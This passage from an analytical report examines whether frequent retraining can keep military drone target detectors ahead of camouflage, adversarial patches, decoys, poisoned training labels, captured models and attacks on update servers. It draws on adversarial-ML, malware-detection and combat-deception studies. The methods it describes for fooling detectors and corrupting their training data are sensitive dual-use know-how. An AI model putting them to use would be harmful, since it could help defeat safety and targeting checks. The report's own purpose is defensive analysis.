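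In the simplest version, with one new patch per round and no old ones, the fresh patches lowered the detectors' scores by 0.10 on average, about a fifth of the grey-square score, and by 0.16 at worst, nearly a third. Every retrained detector withstood first-round patches better than the original did, but patches from later rounds did more damage on average. Training on three patches per round helped, as did keeping the old ones, but retraining only partly restored the detectors' accuracy once the attacker responded with new patches. Retraining barely lowered the score on ordinary pictures, which stayed at 0.58 or 0.59.

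The partial recovery is discouraging because the defender had advantages that no army gets: an immediate, perfect copy of every patch, as many labelled examples as it wanted, and no update delay. But the attacker had an equally unrealistic advantage, complete access to the newest detector in every round. In a war, an update makes the enemy's stolen copy of the detector out of date, and Bayer's experiment leaves out this benefit.

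An outdated copy can still help an attacker, though. Bayer and colleagues tried their patches on 21 other detectors from the YOLO family, none of which had adversarial training. In the versions that kept old patches in training, patches from later rounds tended to degrade these detectors more than first-round patches did, though the trend was uneven. An army that hardens one detector may therefore lead its enemy to find patterns that work better against the army's other detectors.

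### Forgetting the last disguise

In the version with three patches per round, training on only the newest patches also made the detector lose some of its resistance to the previous round's patches. The detector trained on second-round patches was worse at resisting first-round patches than the detector it replaced, and the same thing happened in each of the next three rounds. The problem disappeared when Bayer and colleagues kept all the earlier patches in the training set.

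An enemy could easily exploit this kind of forgetting by going back to last month's paint. Engineers usually mix old pictures of ordinary trucks into an update, and this result suggests they should also include every old disguise, even those crews seem to have abandoned. Storing the pictures costs little, but the list of disguises to check before each release gets longer.

Bayer and colleagues ran five rounds, too few to show whether the contest settles down or goes on indefinitely. Later detectors did somewhat better across all the patches, but there was no trend clear enough to predict further rounds. Each patch took hours to produce, so the team could not run many more rounds. They also warn that other settings might have produced stronger patches.

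The experiment tested only the detection of people, with patches added digitally to the images. A printed patch loses some colour and detail, so the attacks might be weaker outdoors. They might also be stronger, because each test patch was a square half as wide as the shorter side of the person's bounding box, whereas a crew can paint a whole truck.

### How robust can a detector be when first issued?

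Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough. Two papers from August 2026 tried other methods of making models more robust when they are fielded, and neither method needs examples of the enemy's adversarial patches.

The first experiment is the closest to a drone's view of a truck. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find cars from above, using only 780 labelled images of one side street. The attacker's patch went on the roof of the car.

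ARMOR trains the detector in three stages, starting with ordinary images. In the second stage, engineers black out everything outside the labelled boxes and place squares of random noise on the cars, so that the detector has to learn from the car itself and can't rely on a clean roof. After this stage, the detector reported many cars that weren't there, and its average precision on ordinary images fell to 0.64. The third stage mixes complete images back in, which raised the score to 1.00.

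The table gives the average confidence that the detectors assigned to real cars. A detector normally reports an object only if its confidence is at least 0.50. "Ordinary training" means further training on images from the same place, with simulated changes in the weather.

| Test | Ordinary training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Side street, no patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Side street, patch computed for an earlier model | 0.36 | 0.73 |
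| Side street, patch computed for the model under test | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Side street, printed patch on a real car | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Car park filmed by a drone, no patch | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Car park, patch computed for the model under test | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Fast-moving toy cars, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Fast-moving toy cars, printed patch | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The second row matters most for the case for updating. Ordinary training on fresh local images changed the detector's parameters, but a patch computed for the earlier model still pushed its confidence well below the threshold. An enemy with a copy of last month's detector could probably still fool this month's, unless the update was designed to prevent that.

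ARMOR's advantage is smaller than the confidence scores suggest. Under the strongest patch, the detector with ordinary training still had an average precision of 0.95, so it ranked cars above almost everything else in the picture. Lowering the confidence threshold would probably have recovered many of the cars it missed. A lower threshold would be riskier on a drone that flies over varied terrain, where many more objects could be mistaken for trucks.

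ARMOR doesn't make a detector safe from patches either. With an average of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.20, many cars still fall below the threshold. Wang and colleagues also tried five variations on the attack, and the most successful cut the average to 0.48. They computed all their printed patches for the earlier model, so they didn't test how well ARMOR works outdoors against a patch designed to defeat it.

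The method's greatest drawback appeared in tests with toy cars, which Wang and colleagues used because driving real cars fast in a small space was unsafe. Blur lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.65 even without a patch, perhaps because it changes the car's appearance, and the second stage lets the detector learn only from that. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour towards a moving truck might have the same problem. Adding blurred images to the training set might help, but the paper does not test this.

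Two other results bear directly on strike drones. ARMOR also worked on a 5-megabyte detector, small enough for cheap hardware. Under a patch, the detector's confidence was 0.68, compared with 0.55 for the ordinarily trained version. When Wang and colleagues tried adversarial training on their few hundred images, it was unstable and gave bad results in every test, including those without patches. Bayer and colleagues could use a large public collection of photographs, but an army is more likely to have a few hundred in the first days after a new disguise appears.

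### A detector that changes with every frame

The second August paper, *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), describes software for road vehicles. For each video frame, the software uses random numbers to generate ten slightly different versions of a detector, and it scrambles small blocks of the image differently for each version. A patch that fools one version often fails against another. Where the versions disagree most strongly, the software keeps even a low-scoring object as a possible hidden target. An attacker who knows the whole system still can't know which ten versions will run next. In effect, the detector changes several times a second, far faster than any over-the-air update.

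Wu and colleagues printed a patch, attached it to a stop sign and drove a camera towards it. Between 8 and 4 metres from the sign, the patch fooled the ordinary detector in every frame. The AdROD defence cut the attack's average success rate over the whole approach to 2.5 per cent. It was less effective in a third party's vehicle security challenge, which used a different camera and a moving car. There, one patch's success rate fell from 76 to 31 per cent and another's from 72 to 22 per cent. In digital tests, an attacker who knew everything about the defence except its random numbers raised the success rate from 19.5 per cent to at most 25.7 per cent.

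The paper also shows how narrow the protection from adversarial training can be. Wu and colleagues trained one detector on stop signs carrying patches, then attacked it with patches on other objects. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, with ranges where the researchers tried several patches.

| Object carrying the patch | No defence | Adversarial training on stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
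| Stop sign | 38–85% | 9–19% | 15–22% |
| Traffic light | 44–73% | 23–48% | 10–20% |
| Car | 87–91% | 50–61% | 25–29% |
| Person | 59–69% | 65–68% | 9–17% |

Adversarial training did slightly better than AdROD on the object it had been trained for, but was almost useless for detecting people. By the same logic, an army that retrains a detector on striped trucks can't assume it will also find striped artillery.

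On pictures without patches, AdROD is almost as accurate as the unmodified detector, with an average precision of 0.541 against 0.562, but it is much slower. On the Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer made by Nvidia, running all ten versions cut the rate from 66.9 frames a second to 5.4. A Hornet drone can pick out a truck some 9 to 18 seconds before reaching it, which would leave time for about 50 to 100 frames. That might be enough to find the truck, but 5.4 frames a second is slow for steering into a moving one.

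A mode that needs less computation runs the extra versions only when an object the software was already tracking suddenly disappears. It averaged 13.9 frames a second under attack. But if paint hides a truck from the moment it enters the picture, the software never begins to track it, so the defence never activates. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest running the extra versions periodically as a fallback.

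They also tested semi-transparent patterns that covered a whole stop sign. AdROD outperformed the other defences when the pattern was at most 30 per cent opaque, but every detector performed worse at higher opacities. Paint on a truck is fully opaque and can cover most of the vehicle, so it may be a harder problem than the small patches in most of these tests.

### Monthly retraining against malware

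Malware detection has a much longer record of periodic retraining under attack. A malware detector classifies programs as harmful or harmless. Criminals keep altering their programs to get past it, and security firms keep retraining it. Researchers have archives of real programs with dates, so they can replay several years of this contest and test different defences on the same data.

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested detector updates on about 225,000 Android apps from Google's app store. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, then updated it every month until December 2024. For each update, they supplied correct labels for the 400 new apps the detector was least certain about. They used the first six months for tuning and reported results for the remaining 30.

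The attacker takes a malicious app and adds pieces of harmless ones, up to 100 of them, until the harmless features outweigh the suspicious ones. The malicious code still works. The researchers scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. Even without an attacker, the best detector scored only 48.1, which shows how hard it is to keep up with ordinary change.

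In the first attack test, Herzog and colleagues attacked each month's updated detector but kept the altered apps out of the training data. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector got 96 to 100 per cent of previously detected malware past almost every conventional design, and 64 per cent past the most resistant one. An attacker who knew nothing about the detector and added pieces at random still succeeded 62 per cent of the time on average. Three years of monthly updates on ordinary new apps had given the conventional detectors very little protection.

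The researchers then let the altered apps into the monthly training data, which greatly helped some detectors. The attacker's success rate fell from 100 to 26 per cent against a detector called DRMD, and from 97 to 20 per cent against one of the researchers' own designs. But it remained at 100 per cent against Drebin, an older detector, and at 97 per cent against TIF, which dates from 2026. All the detectors got the same number of new labels each month and faced the same method of attack, so the results differed because of how the detectors were built and trained.

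Updating a detector such as Drebin, which looks for Android malware, may achieve nothing. Drebin scores an app by adding up a weight for each of its features, and harmless features have negative weights. Retraining can change the weights, but as long as some remain negative, an attacker can add enough harmless features to cancel the suspicious ones, however quickly or often the defenders retrain.

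In a further test, the attacker kept altering each app until the detector rated it harmless with such high confidence that nobody would select it for labelling. The battlefield equivalent is a truck disguised so well that nobody reviews the footage. The extra alterations raised the attacker's success rate against some detectors but lowered it slightly against DRMD, to 21 per cent. Avoiding labelling therefore helped the attacker less than one might expect, at least where every app stays in an archive that somebody could examine.

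### A design that one class of attack can't evade

Herzog and colleagues also built MalSets, a detector that attackers can't evade by adding harmless features. It evaluates each feature separately and keeps the strongest signals instead of adding them all up. In its final stage, a signal can raise the malware score but never lower it. None of the five attacks in the study got a single detected app past MalSets in any month, and this protection didn't depend on retraining.

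The drawback is that MalSets can't use any feature as evidence that an app is harmless. With no attack, its F1 score was 38.4, compared with 48.1 for a similar detector without this restriction. When the attacker altered every malicious app and the other detectors could learn from the results, the best of them scored 36.7, 1.7 points below MalSets. A defender who rarely meets this kind of attack could reasonably choose the less restricted detector and retrain it.

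The guarantee covers features an attacker adds but not suspicious features the attacker removes, and it doesn't protect the training data. Painting stripes on a truck adds a pattern and also covers the green surface, so a camera-based detector probably couldn't have the same guarantee. A more realistic lesson for designers is to rely on features that an enemy can't easily remove, such as an engine's heat.

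The malware results differ from Bayer's on forgetting. During the tuning months, one of Herzog's designs scored 3.9 points higher when the researchers updated it on only the 400 newest labels than when they also used older ones. This makes sense if old malware goes out of circulation and newer apps are a better guide to future ones. Camouflage is closer to Bayer's contest because a crew can bring back an old pattern at any time.

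### Hardening against one attack at a time

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studied a detector built to keep up with changes in malware. The detector converts Windows programs into images and classifies them with an image-recognition network, which makes it more like a drone's software than the Android detectors are. In each of five monthly rounds, the researchers trained it on a fixed set of older programs and 500 recent ones, then tested it on the following month's malware.

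One attack on the image network made tiny changes across the whole image and succeeded every time. Another, MalGuise, rewrites a program's instructions without changing what the program does, and it succeeded only 13 per cent of the time. When Li and colleagues ran MalGuise on a different detector, which reads a program's raw bytes, it succeeded over 90 per cent of the time. They think the image network is naturally insensitive to small local changes. If so, a design choice made for other reasons stopped most MalGuise attacks before anyone retrained the model to resist them.

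Adversarial training then cut the success rate of the image attack to 3.2 per cent and of MalGuise to 5.1 per cent, but only for detectors trained against that same attack. The image attack still succeeded every time against detectors trained on MalGuise, and training on image changes shifted MalGuise's success rate by at most a few percentage points.

The protection also failed against a stronger version of the same attack. When the attacker could make changes four times as large, the failure rate of the best detector trained on small changes rose from 3.2 to 76 per cent. Training on the larger changes reduced it to 12 per cent, but the detector then caught 58 per cent of ordinary malware, down from 70 per cent.

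More adversarial training isn't always better. When the researchers altered only the recent malware in the training set, MalGuise's success rate was 5.1 per cent and the detector still caught 70 per cent of ordinary malware. When they altered the older malware too, MalGuise's success rate fell only to 3.2 per cent, but the detector caught just 31 per cent of ordinary malware. A monthly update also took more than 18 hours instead of about 46 minutes.

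The 46 minutes is encouraging for supporters of fast updating because it includes the time needed to create the altered malware. Li and colleagues ran MalGuise on their own malware collection and trained on the results, rather than waiting for criminals to use it. An army could likewise paint captured trucks or draw patterns on labelled pictures, and start retraining before the enemy uses such a deception. The image attack is less realistic because it changes the picture that the detector makes from a program, and the changed picture needn't correspond to any program that would run.

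### Which battlefield tricks should yield to retraining?

New paint is a good candidate for retraining because the pattern is visible, many vehicles may carry something similar, and crews without a copy of the detector have to guess what will fool it. In the ARMOR experiments, squares of random noise lowered most defended detectors' confidence only to between about 0.78 and 0.90, while computed patches lowered it to between 0.14 and 0.48. If the stripes on Russian trucks are guesswork, retraining could well defeat them, provided engineers train on many patterns and keep the old ones in the training data. But none of these experiments covered a whole vehicle in paint, so the size of the effect is unknown.

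A computed patch is harder to counter if the enemy has a copy of the detector or of a similar model. Bayer's results suggest that retraining alone will recover only part of the lost accuracy, and an update not designed to counter the patch may hardly help. Against such an enemy, better training methods and randomised detectors should come first, with updates added to make stolen copies less useful.

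If a net or smoke hides everything that distinguishes a truck, retraining won't help, and the drone needs another sensor or another angle.

The experiments largely leave decoys untested. Wu and colleagues explicitly exclude them, and the other image experiments concentrate on real objects that a detector misses. Some of the remedies may even make decoys more effective, because a more tolerant detector may also accept decoys as real. ARMOR's second stage produced many false alarms, which its third stage corrected. An army that retrains a model against camouflage should also test it on decoys.

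Researchers' greatest advantage over an army is knowing the right answer for every example, including those the detector missed. Retraining therefore probably succeeds less often in war than in the laboratory.

The attackers in these experiments also have advantages that armies lack. Bayer's attacker gets the newest detector every round and needs a few hours to respond. Some of the malware attackers can submit an altered app, read its score and try again. A Russian crew learns only whether its truck came back, and if it did, the crew can't tell whether the paint worked or no drone was looking. This makes it much harder for crews to improve their patterns, so a slow retraining team has more time than it would in a laboratory contest.

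## Can the enemy mislead or tamper with the retraining process?

Unlike a laboratory team, an army has to work out for itself what its pictures show, often from blurred video that ends in an explosion, and the enemy has every reason to mislead it. If the army retrains its detector on its own combat footage, a mistake in reading that footage can do harm more than once, because it can also go into the next model.

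### Strikes that only look successful

A truck that a drone misses goes unrecorded. When the drone destroys a decoy, however, it may send back a clear picture all the way down, and its crew mistakenly records a kill.

Ukraine's dummy Patriot air-defence systems show how convincing the false record can be. Two US Army air-defence officers, Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, describe them in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Russian officials had claimed at least five destroyed Patriot systems by May 2025, and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and was still using Patriots. The officers credit the decoys for the discrepancy, though some of it might come from Russia counting single launchers or radars as systems, and Ukraine doesn't publish its real losses.

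The dummies are made of painted wood, metal and scrapped parts. They don't have to be very good, because jamming and air defences have pushed both armies towards cheap reconnaissance drones with low-resolution video. Soldiers stay near each dummy and move it around as a real crew would. They keep tending it after a strike, which gives the Russians false confidence that they hit something real. Looking at the site again, the most obvious check an analyst could make, therefore doesn't expose the dummy.

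Some Russian footage of supposed successes shows inflatable decoys. Litnarovych, in *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine*, cites a Forces News report about a video of a strike on an apparent M270 rocket launcher, which was a balloon designed by Viktor Talanov. Many such decoys contain heat sources, so they also look real to a thermal camera.

Russia also uses decoys. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) describes cheap inflatable aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems, some of them from China. In December 2026 Ukraine's 42nd Brigade published footage of a dummy Kozerog launcher. According to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, Russian troops put such dummies in plain view close to real weapons. After the real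 weapon fires, Ukrainian drone crews search for it and find the dummy first. In another case the Russians disguised a wrecked tank as the one that had been firing and hid the working tank in a shelter nearby.

### What investigators found in Kosovo

The public can't compare claimed and real hits in Ukraine while the war goes on. NATO made that comparison after its 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, in which Serbian forces in Kosovo made heavy use of decoys. Pilots filed 1,955 reports of hits on mobile targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* explains that investigators required at least one source besides the pilot's report, such as cockpit video or later imagery. They confirmed 1,102 strikes, 25 of which were on decoys, according to the magazine's *True Blue* (2000).

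The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* breaks down the 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. The last column shows what each group would have added to a training set if engineers had labelled every reported target as a tank or gun.

| What investigators concluded | Reports | As a training label |
|---|---|---|
| Wreck found on site | 26 | Correct |
| Confirmed by other sources | 67 | Probably correct |
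| Repeat report of a hit already counted | 19 | Same vehicle entered twice |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 | Unknown |
| Decoy | 9 | Wrong |

Only about half of the labels would have been reliable. The count of nine decoys is also a minimum, since some of the 60 unconfirmed targets may have been decoys too.

Even these figures are disputed. A Serbian general admitted losing 13 tanks, and *Newsweek* obtained a document that put the number of tanks hit at 14. *True Blue*, whose author had been an Air Force consultant, says that the document was a working draft from one part of the investigation, and that the Serbs had brought in about a hundred heavy transporters to remove damaged vehicles before the survey team arrived. If so, a strike could have hit a real vehicle and left no wreck to find, and an analyst who relabelled every such strike as a decoy would have introduced new errors.

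Phil Haun, who flew A-10 attack aircraft in the campaign, went back in 2010 to check six of his strikes. On 12 May 1999 he had bombed a long metal building after seeing tank tracks leading to it and empty earth revetments beside it. The building burned with yellowish-green smoke. A-10s had seen the same smoke the day before, when they hit a building where a drone had filmed military vehicles moving inside. Haun counted his strike as a success for 11 years. The family who owned the building explained that the Serbian tanks had left a day before the strike and that the bombs had killed 60 sheep, Haun (2019) writes in *Attacking Fielded Forces*. Witnesses confirmed his reports of the strikes where he had seen the target itself, and this was the only one where he had inferred what was there from other clues.

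During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported striking about 100 of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. The Department of Defense later cited a survey that found most of these, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles, or objects that looked like Scuds to the aircraft's sensors.

These error rates don't apply to Ukraine, because Haun searched for targets with binoculars from above 10,000 feet, while an FPV drone films its target from a few metres away. But the cases show that experienced people can be wrong about a strike for years when nobody visits the site.

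### How a false kill becomes a wrong label

Strike footage is attractive training material because it shows targets close up and the crew's report seems to identify them. If the crew reported a rocket launcher, a labeller can draw a box around the object and write "rocket launcher". If the object was actually a balloon, training on that label makes the detector give balloons of that shape a higher score as rocket launchers.

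A few scattered labeling mistakes do little harm in a large training set, because they have little in common and the correct labels outweigh them. Decoys can do more harm because they cause the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose engineers add 200 new pictures labeled as launchers, but 50 of them show the same model of inflatable decoy. Real launchers vary with mud, damage and netting, while the inflatables all look alike, so the detector may learn to recognize the decoys better than real launchers.

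Missed vehicles do a different kind of damage, because most detector training treats any part of an image without a box as background. If a labeller misses a striped truck, the image becomes an example of stripes with no vehicle present, and training on it lowers the detector's scores for similar trucks. A disguise that fools the labellers can therefore make the next detector worse than the current one.

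This second error is probably the more dangerous for an army with plenty of cheap drones. Such an army can spare some drones for balloons, but if its detector has learned to ignore striped trucks, it will miss real targets. Haun makes a similar point about Kosovo, where bombs were plentiful and targets rare, so pilots preferred wasting some bombs on decoys to letting real vehicles escape. Attacking a false target is a more serious error when weapons are scarce and expensive, or when drones attack near civilians without an operator's approval.

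Ordinary testing may not reveal either fault. If the same people label the training and test pictures from the same kind of footage, both sets contain the same mistakes. If they label every balloon as a launcher, a detector that does the same gets a perfect score, and one that correctly rejects the balloons appears to have got worse. When the current model drafts the boxes used for labelling, its errors can pass to its successor in the same way.

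### What limits the errors

Later pictures can correct many labels. Haun notes that if a target disappeared when a bomb hit it, it was probably a decoy. A drone that returns an hour after the strike may find a burnt hull, a heap of plywood or nothing. The Modern War Institute article opens with a scene in which Russian bloggers look again at a strike video and notice wooden missiles and an unusual generator. By then, according to the article, a decoy has already delayed the enemy as intended. But the discovery still comes in time for a training set if nobody has used the footage yet.

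This puts fast updating in conflict with clean data. A team that wants a new model within 72 hours has to label footage before much of the later evidence exists. Toroi (2024) argues in *The Persistent Effectiveness of Decoys in Land Forces’ Operations* that pressure to strike quickly helps decoys because it leaves less time to confirm a target. Pressure to retrain quickly should help them for the same reason. As a compromise, the team could use clear cases at once and hold doubtful footage back for a week or two.

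A second kind of sensor also helps, because a plywood radar is cold, doesn't transmit and makes no engine noise. The enemy can add heaters and transmitters, as Talanov's inflatables already partly do, but each addition makes the decoy more expensive and harder to move. Toroi argues that a high-fidelity decoy now has to match the real object's heat, sound and radio emissions as well as its looks. Small strike drones rarely carry the sensors to check all of these, so the evidence would have to come from other aircraft or ground stations, and someone would have to match it to the right video.

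Labelers can apply the rule that NATO used after Kosovo and accept a label only when a second source supports it. NATO's investigators left more than two-fifths of the reports unconfirmed. Ukraine could discard that share of its ordinary footage, because it has far more than it can label, but discarding that share of the first few dozen pictures of a new disguise would do more harm. The two sources must also be independent, because two analysts who watch the same blurred video will often make the same mistake.

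The remaining safeguard is an alarm for out-of-distribution inputs. Software can compare the detector's internal signals for a new image with those for the training images, and flag the image if they differ too much. This could expose a truck in strange paint even when the detector doesn't recognise it as a truck.

Alarms for unfamiliar images have two weaknesses here. First, most unfamiliar sights in war, such as new craters, burnt trees and odd weather, aren't deception. At 30 frames a second, an alarm that wrongly flagged one frame in 1,000 would go off about every 33 seconds on every video stream. Engineers could require several suspicious frames in a row, but the alarm would then miss some brief appearances. Second, a good decoy looks familiar because its maker copied something in the training set, so it wouldn't set off the alarm. These alarms should therefore be more useful against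 camouflage than against decoys.

### Staging scenes for the enemy's cameras

A side that knows its enemy retrains on combat footage can try to choose what the footage contains. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) summarises American doctrine, which normally treats the enemy's sensors as a route to the commander, whose decision is the real target. Frequent retraining makes the detector a target too. The effect on a detector can last until someone finds and removes the bad examples from its training data, whereas a trick played on a commander stops working when the commander sees through it.

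A detector can come to rely on any feature that regularly accompanies a label, including features the enemy controls. If the real vehicles in recent footage all share a conspicuous feature they don't need, retraining may teach the detector to depend on it. The enemy can then remove that feature on the day of an attack. Training a detector to reject dummies may also teach it to reject real vehicles that look similar.

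Russia's mannequins could lead Ukraine to retrain its detectors in a way that makes them miss real soldiers, even if nobody intends it. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports that Russian forces have begun placing fake air-defence teams along roads in occupied territory. UNN says the aim is to distract Ukrainian drones that use machine vision, which makes this one of the few decoys reportedly meant for software. If Ukraine taught its detectors to ignore figures that stand still beside a road, a real gunner might be safer standing still. Neither outlet reports whether the mannequins work.

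Édouard Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, wants armies to aim deception at the whole automated chain of sensing and classification. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) presents the effect on automated classifiers as a proposal, not an observed result. Maurin also expects a false signature to work mainly when the enemy first meets it, because a system trained on confirmed examples will label a known fake correctly. This favours updating. When the 42nd Brigade exposed the dummy Kozerog, it also obtained pictures that engineers could label as a dummy.

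Decoys have one advantage over paint, because a crew that finds its dummy in pieces knows that it fooled someone. Maurin used the same principle on people in January 2025, when he faked a radio call for help from a trench that either side might have held. Within two minutes, a Ukrainian drone filmed soldiers coming out to check, which showed that the Russians held the trench. An army can improve its dummies by watching which ones attract drones, although it may not know whether a pilot or a detector chose the target.

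Teaching a detector a false cue is much harder for the enemy than wasting one drone. The enemy has to guess which footage engineers will use and how they will label it, then stage enough scenes to affect the result. The small, recent datasets that make fast updates possible are the easiest to influence from the battlefield. Twenty staged scenes would have little effect in an archive of 5 million frames, but they could dominate an urgent update based on 250 new pictures.

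### Corrupting shared data

Someone with access to the archive can poison the data more directly, by changing the pictures or labels instead of staging anything. Getting access doesn't always require a break-in, since volunteers and private companies help label Ukrainian footage. Some drone makers also train on open-source material, which anyone can add to by posting a video.

Sharing one archive among many developers can both reduce and increase this risk. The ministry can check data once, to a higher standard than a small company could. But false labels that get past that check can affect every model trained on the archive, and if all of an army's drones have the same blind spot, one type can't find what another misses. Outside developers also can't copy or extract the footage, so fewer people may be able to notice that something is wrong with it.

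In 2022 Ukraine accused Russian hackers of preparing malware to steal information from DELTA, the system that collects the footage. Ukrainian officials said they had stopped the campaign at the preparation stage but that attacks continued, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. That campaign was meant to steal data, but an intruder who can copy video may be unable to change its label, and a subtle change would still have to pass checks by people who know the material.

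The main defences are good record-keeping and a trusted set of test pictures. If the archive records who supplied and labelled each image, engineers can remove everything from a suspect source and retrain without it. A small test set with strong evidence for its labels, which very few people can edit, can show when new data has made a model worse. Neither defence requires engineers to know what the enemy did. Where possible, they should correct the labels on hostile examples and keep them, since correctly labelled attacks made some of the malware detectors harder to fool.

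### The attack on Russia's "1001" firmware

An enemy that can't corrupt an update may still be able to block it. In July 2025 unknown hackers attacked the servers that distribute "1001", modified firmware for Chinese-made DJI drones. Russian Hackers for the Front, a volunteer group, develops the firmware, which removes the manufacturer's limits on where and how high a drone may fly, hides the drone from a common drone-detection system and lets it fly without satellite navigation.

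The group doesn't offer the file for public download, in part to keep it from Ukraine. Service centres install it from special laptops, called terminals, that receive new versions from the group's servers. The hackers broke into the servers, displayed a false message on the terminals and then turned the servers off. The group told operators to disconnect their terminals in case the hackers still had access to them.

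Reports agree that the attack interrupted distribution, and nothing public shows that it altered the firmware. The group first called the risk of malicious code "extremely low". It later said it had checked the versions installed during the week before the attack and found no changes, according to Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*. As the victim, the group had an interest in keeping its users' trust, and its check covered only one week. But it disclosed the attack itself and told its users to stop work, so it wasn't simply trying to hide the attack.

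Shakirov estimates the disruption from the group's own totals, which outsiders can't verify. The group claimed a total of 100,000 converted drones in August 2024, 200,000 in March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May, or roughly 500 to 560 a day. At that rate, a ten-day stoppage would have delayed about 5,000 to 5,600 drones, although other modified firmware was available. The Record later wrote that the breach had disabled the system only briefly. Drones that already had the firmware could keep flying.

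Nobody claimed responsibility. Shakirov considers Ukrainian military intelligence a reasonable guess, partly because it had taken credit for attacking another volunteer project in February 2024, which left users unable to update their drone controllers. Ukraine's volunteer "IT Army" also claimed credit for the February attack.

Nobody was retraining a detector in the 1001 firmware, so the case is evidence only about the delivery of updates. It suggests that the timing of an attack on update servers could matter more than its length. If an army depends on updates to recognise new camouflage, an enemy could disable the servers just before repainting its own trucks. A week's outage would do little harm at an ordinary time, but at the start of an offensive it could leave every drone with a detector that the enemy knows how to fool. Signing update packages protects drones from altered files but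 does not restore a disabled server.

Several independent servers and a way to install updates from offline copies would make this kind of attack less effective, but would also give the enemy more copies to steal. Shakirov mentions occasional reports that a version of 1001 had leaked despite the restrictions.

### Captured models

Strike drones usually destroy themselves, but some crash without exploding, so when an army uses thousands of them, the enemy will capture some. If one in 200 of the 10,000 Hornets that Ukraine used over the summer came down intact, Russia would have 50 of them. Hackers can also steal technical documents from manufacturers. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian hackers paralyze operations of major Russian drone manufacturer* reports that documents stolen from a Russian company in July 2025 went to specialists in Ukraine's forces.

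An enemy with a copy of the model can measure which disguises lower the detector's score before painting any trucks. Encryption makes the parameters harder to extract. But the drone has to decrypt the model to use it, and an enemy who captures a working drone may be able to learn something about the model from the drone's behaviour without reading the file.

Frequent updates make a captured detector less useful to the enemy. Suppose Russia needs six weeks to recover a drone, study its detector, design a pattern and paint enough trucks, while Ukraine issues a new model every two weeks. By the time the trucks were painted, Ukraine's detector would be at least two or three versions newer than the one the pattern was designed for. Painting is probably the slowest step, and more computing power would not speed it up much.

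How well an update protects against attacks built on a stolen copy depends on how much it changes the detector. In the car-detection experiments by Wang and colleagues, a patch computed for an earlier version of an ordinarily trained detector did less damage than one computed for the current version, but it still pushed average confidence below the usual threshold. Routine retraining preserves much of the old model, including many of its weaknesses. An army that wants to make stolen copies useless has to make deeper changes, for instance by training the detector from scratch or using a different design, and these take longer to test.

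Updates also reveal information to an enemy that captures two successive versions of the software, because it can compare how they respond to its disguises. If the newer version finds striped trucks and the older one doesn't, the enemy knows that its opponent has noticed the stripes. If both still miss trucks with swirls, it knows to use swirls next. Even a captured copy of last month's version remains useful, because it shows how every drone that hasn't been updated will respond.

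An army that fields drones in large numbers should assume that the enemy has a recent copy of its detector, and updating is one of the few ways to make that copy less useful. Updates help most when the new model reaches most of the fleet quickly and differs a lot from the old one. Small weekly corrections that reach a third of the drones would leave a captured model mostly useful.

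## What can go wrong when an update is barely tested?

A major change to a detector makes captured copies less useful to the enemy, but it also gives engineers more new behaviour to check. If they skip the checks, the updated detector may find the striped trucks that prompted the update but be worse at recognising other things.

### Regressions behind a better average

An update causes a regression when it breaks something that worked before. Machine-learning researchers measure regressions by counting the test examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these negative flips, and their share of all test examples is the negative flip rate.

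Overall accuracy can hide them. As an invented example, suppose a team runs two versions of a detector on the same 1,000 pictures.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

On a test of 1,000 pictures, the old version got 900 right and the new one got 920, so a team that compares only the totals sees an improvement of two percentage points. It misses the negative flips, the 30 pictures (3 per cent) that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. These matter little if they are scattered across all kinds of picture, but if all 30 show tanks under netting, the update has replaced one weakness with another.

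Bayer and colleagues found that keeping old pictures in the training set helps a detector remember earlier disguises. The updated detector can still get wrong what the old one got right, an error called a negative flip. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that the obvious method, retraining on old and new data together, still produces a high rate of these errors. The paper instead proposes setting each parameter somewhere between its old value and its new one.

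Adding a class of object carries a similar risk. Engineers might add "inflatable launcher" so that the detector stops reporting balloons as weapons. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) covers this kind of update. It describes negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) as typically occurring near a decision boundary, where the old model was only just right. On a drone, these could be trucks a few pixels wide, or real launchers that look a bit like the balloon.

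A new network design trained on the same data may also get different examples wrong, even if it makes fewer errors in total, according to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024). An army that switches designs to make stolen copies useless should expect this. The paper also describes regressions of robustness, in which an attacker can fool the new model with a trick that the old one withstood. A test on ordinary pictures of trucks would not reveal this fault.

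### Civilian vehicles on the same road

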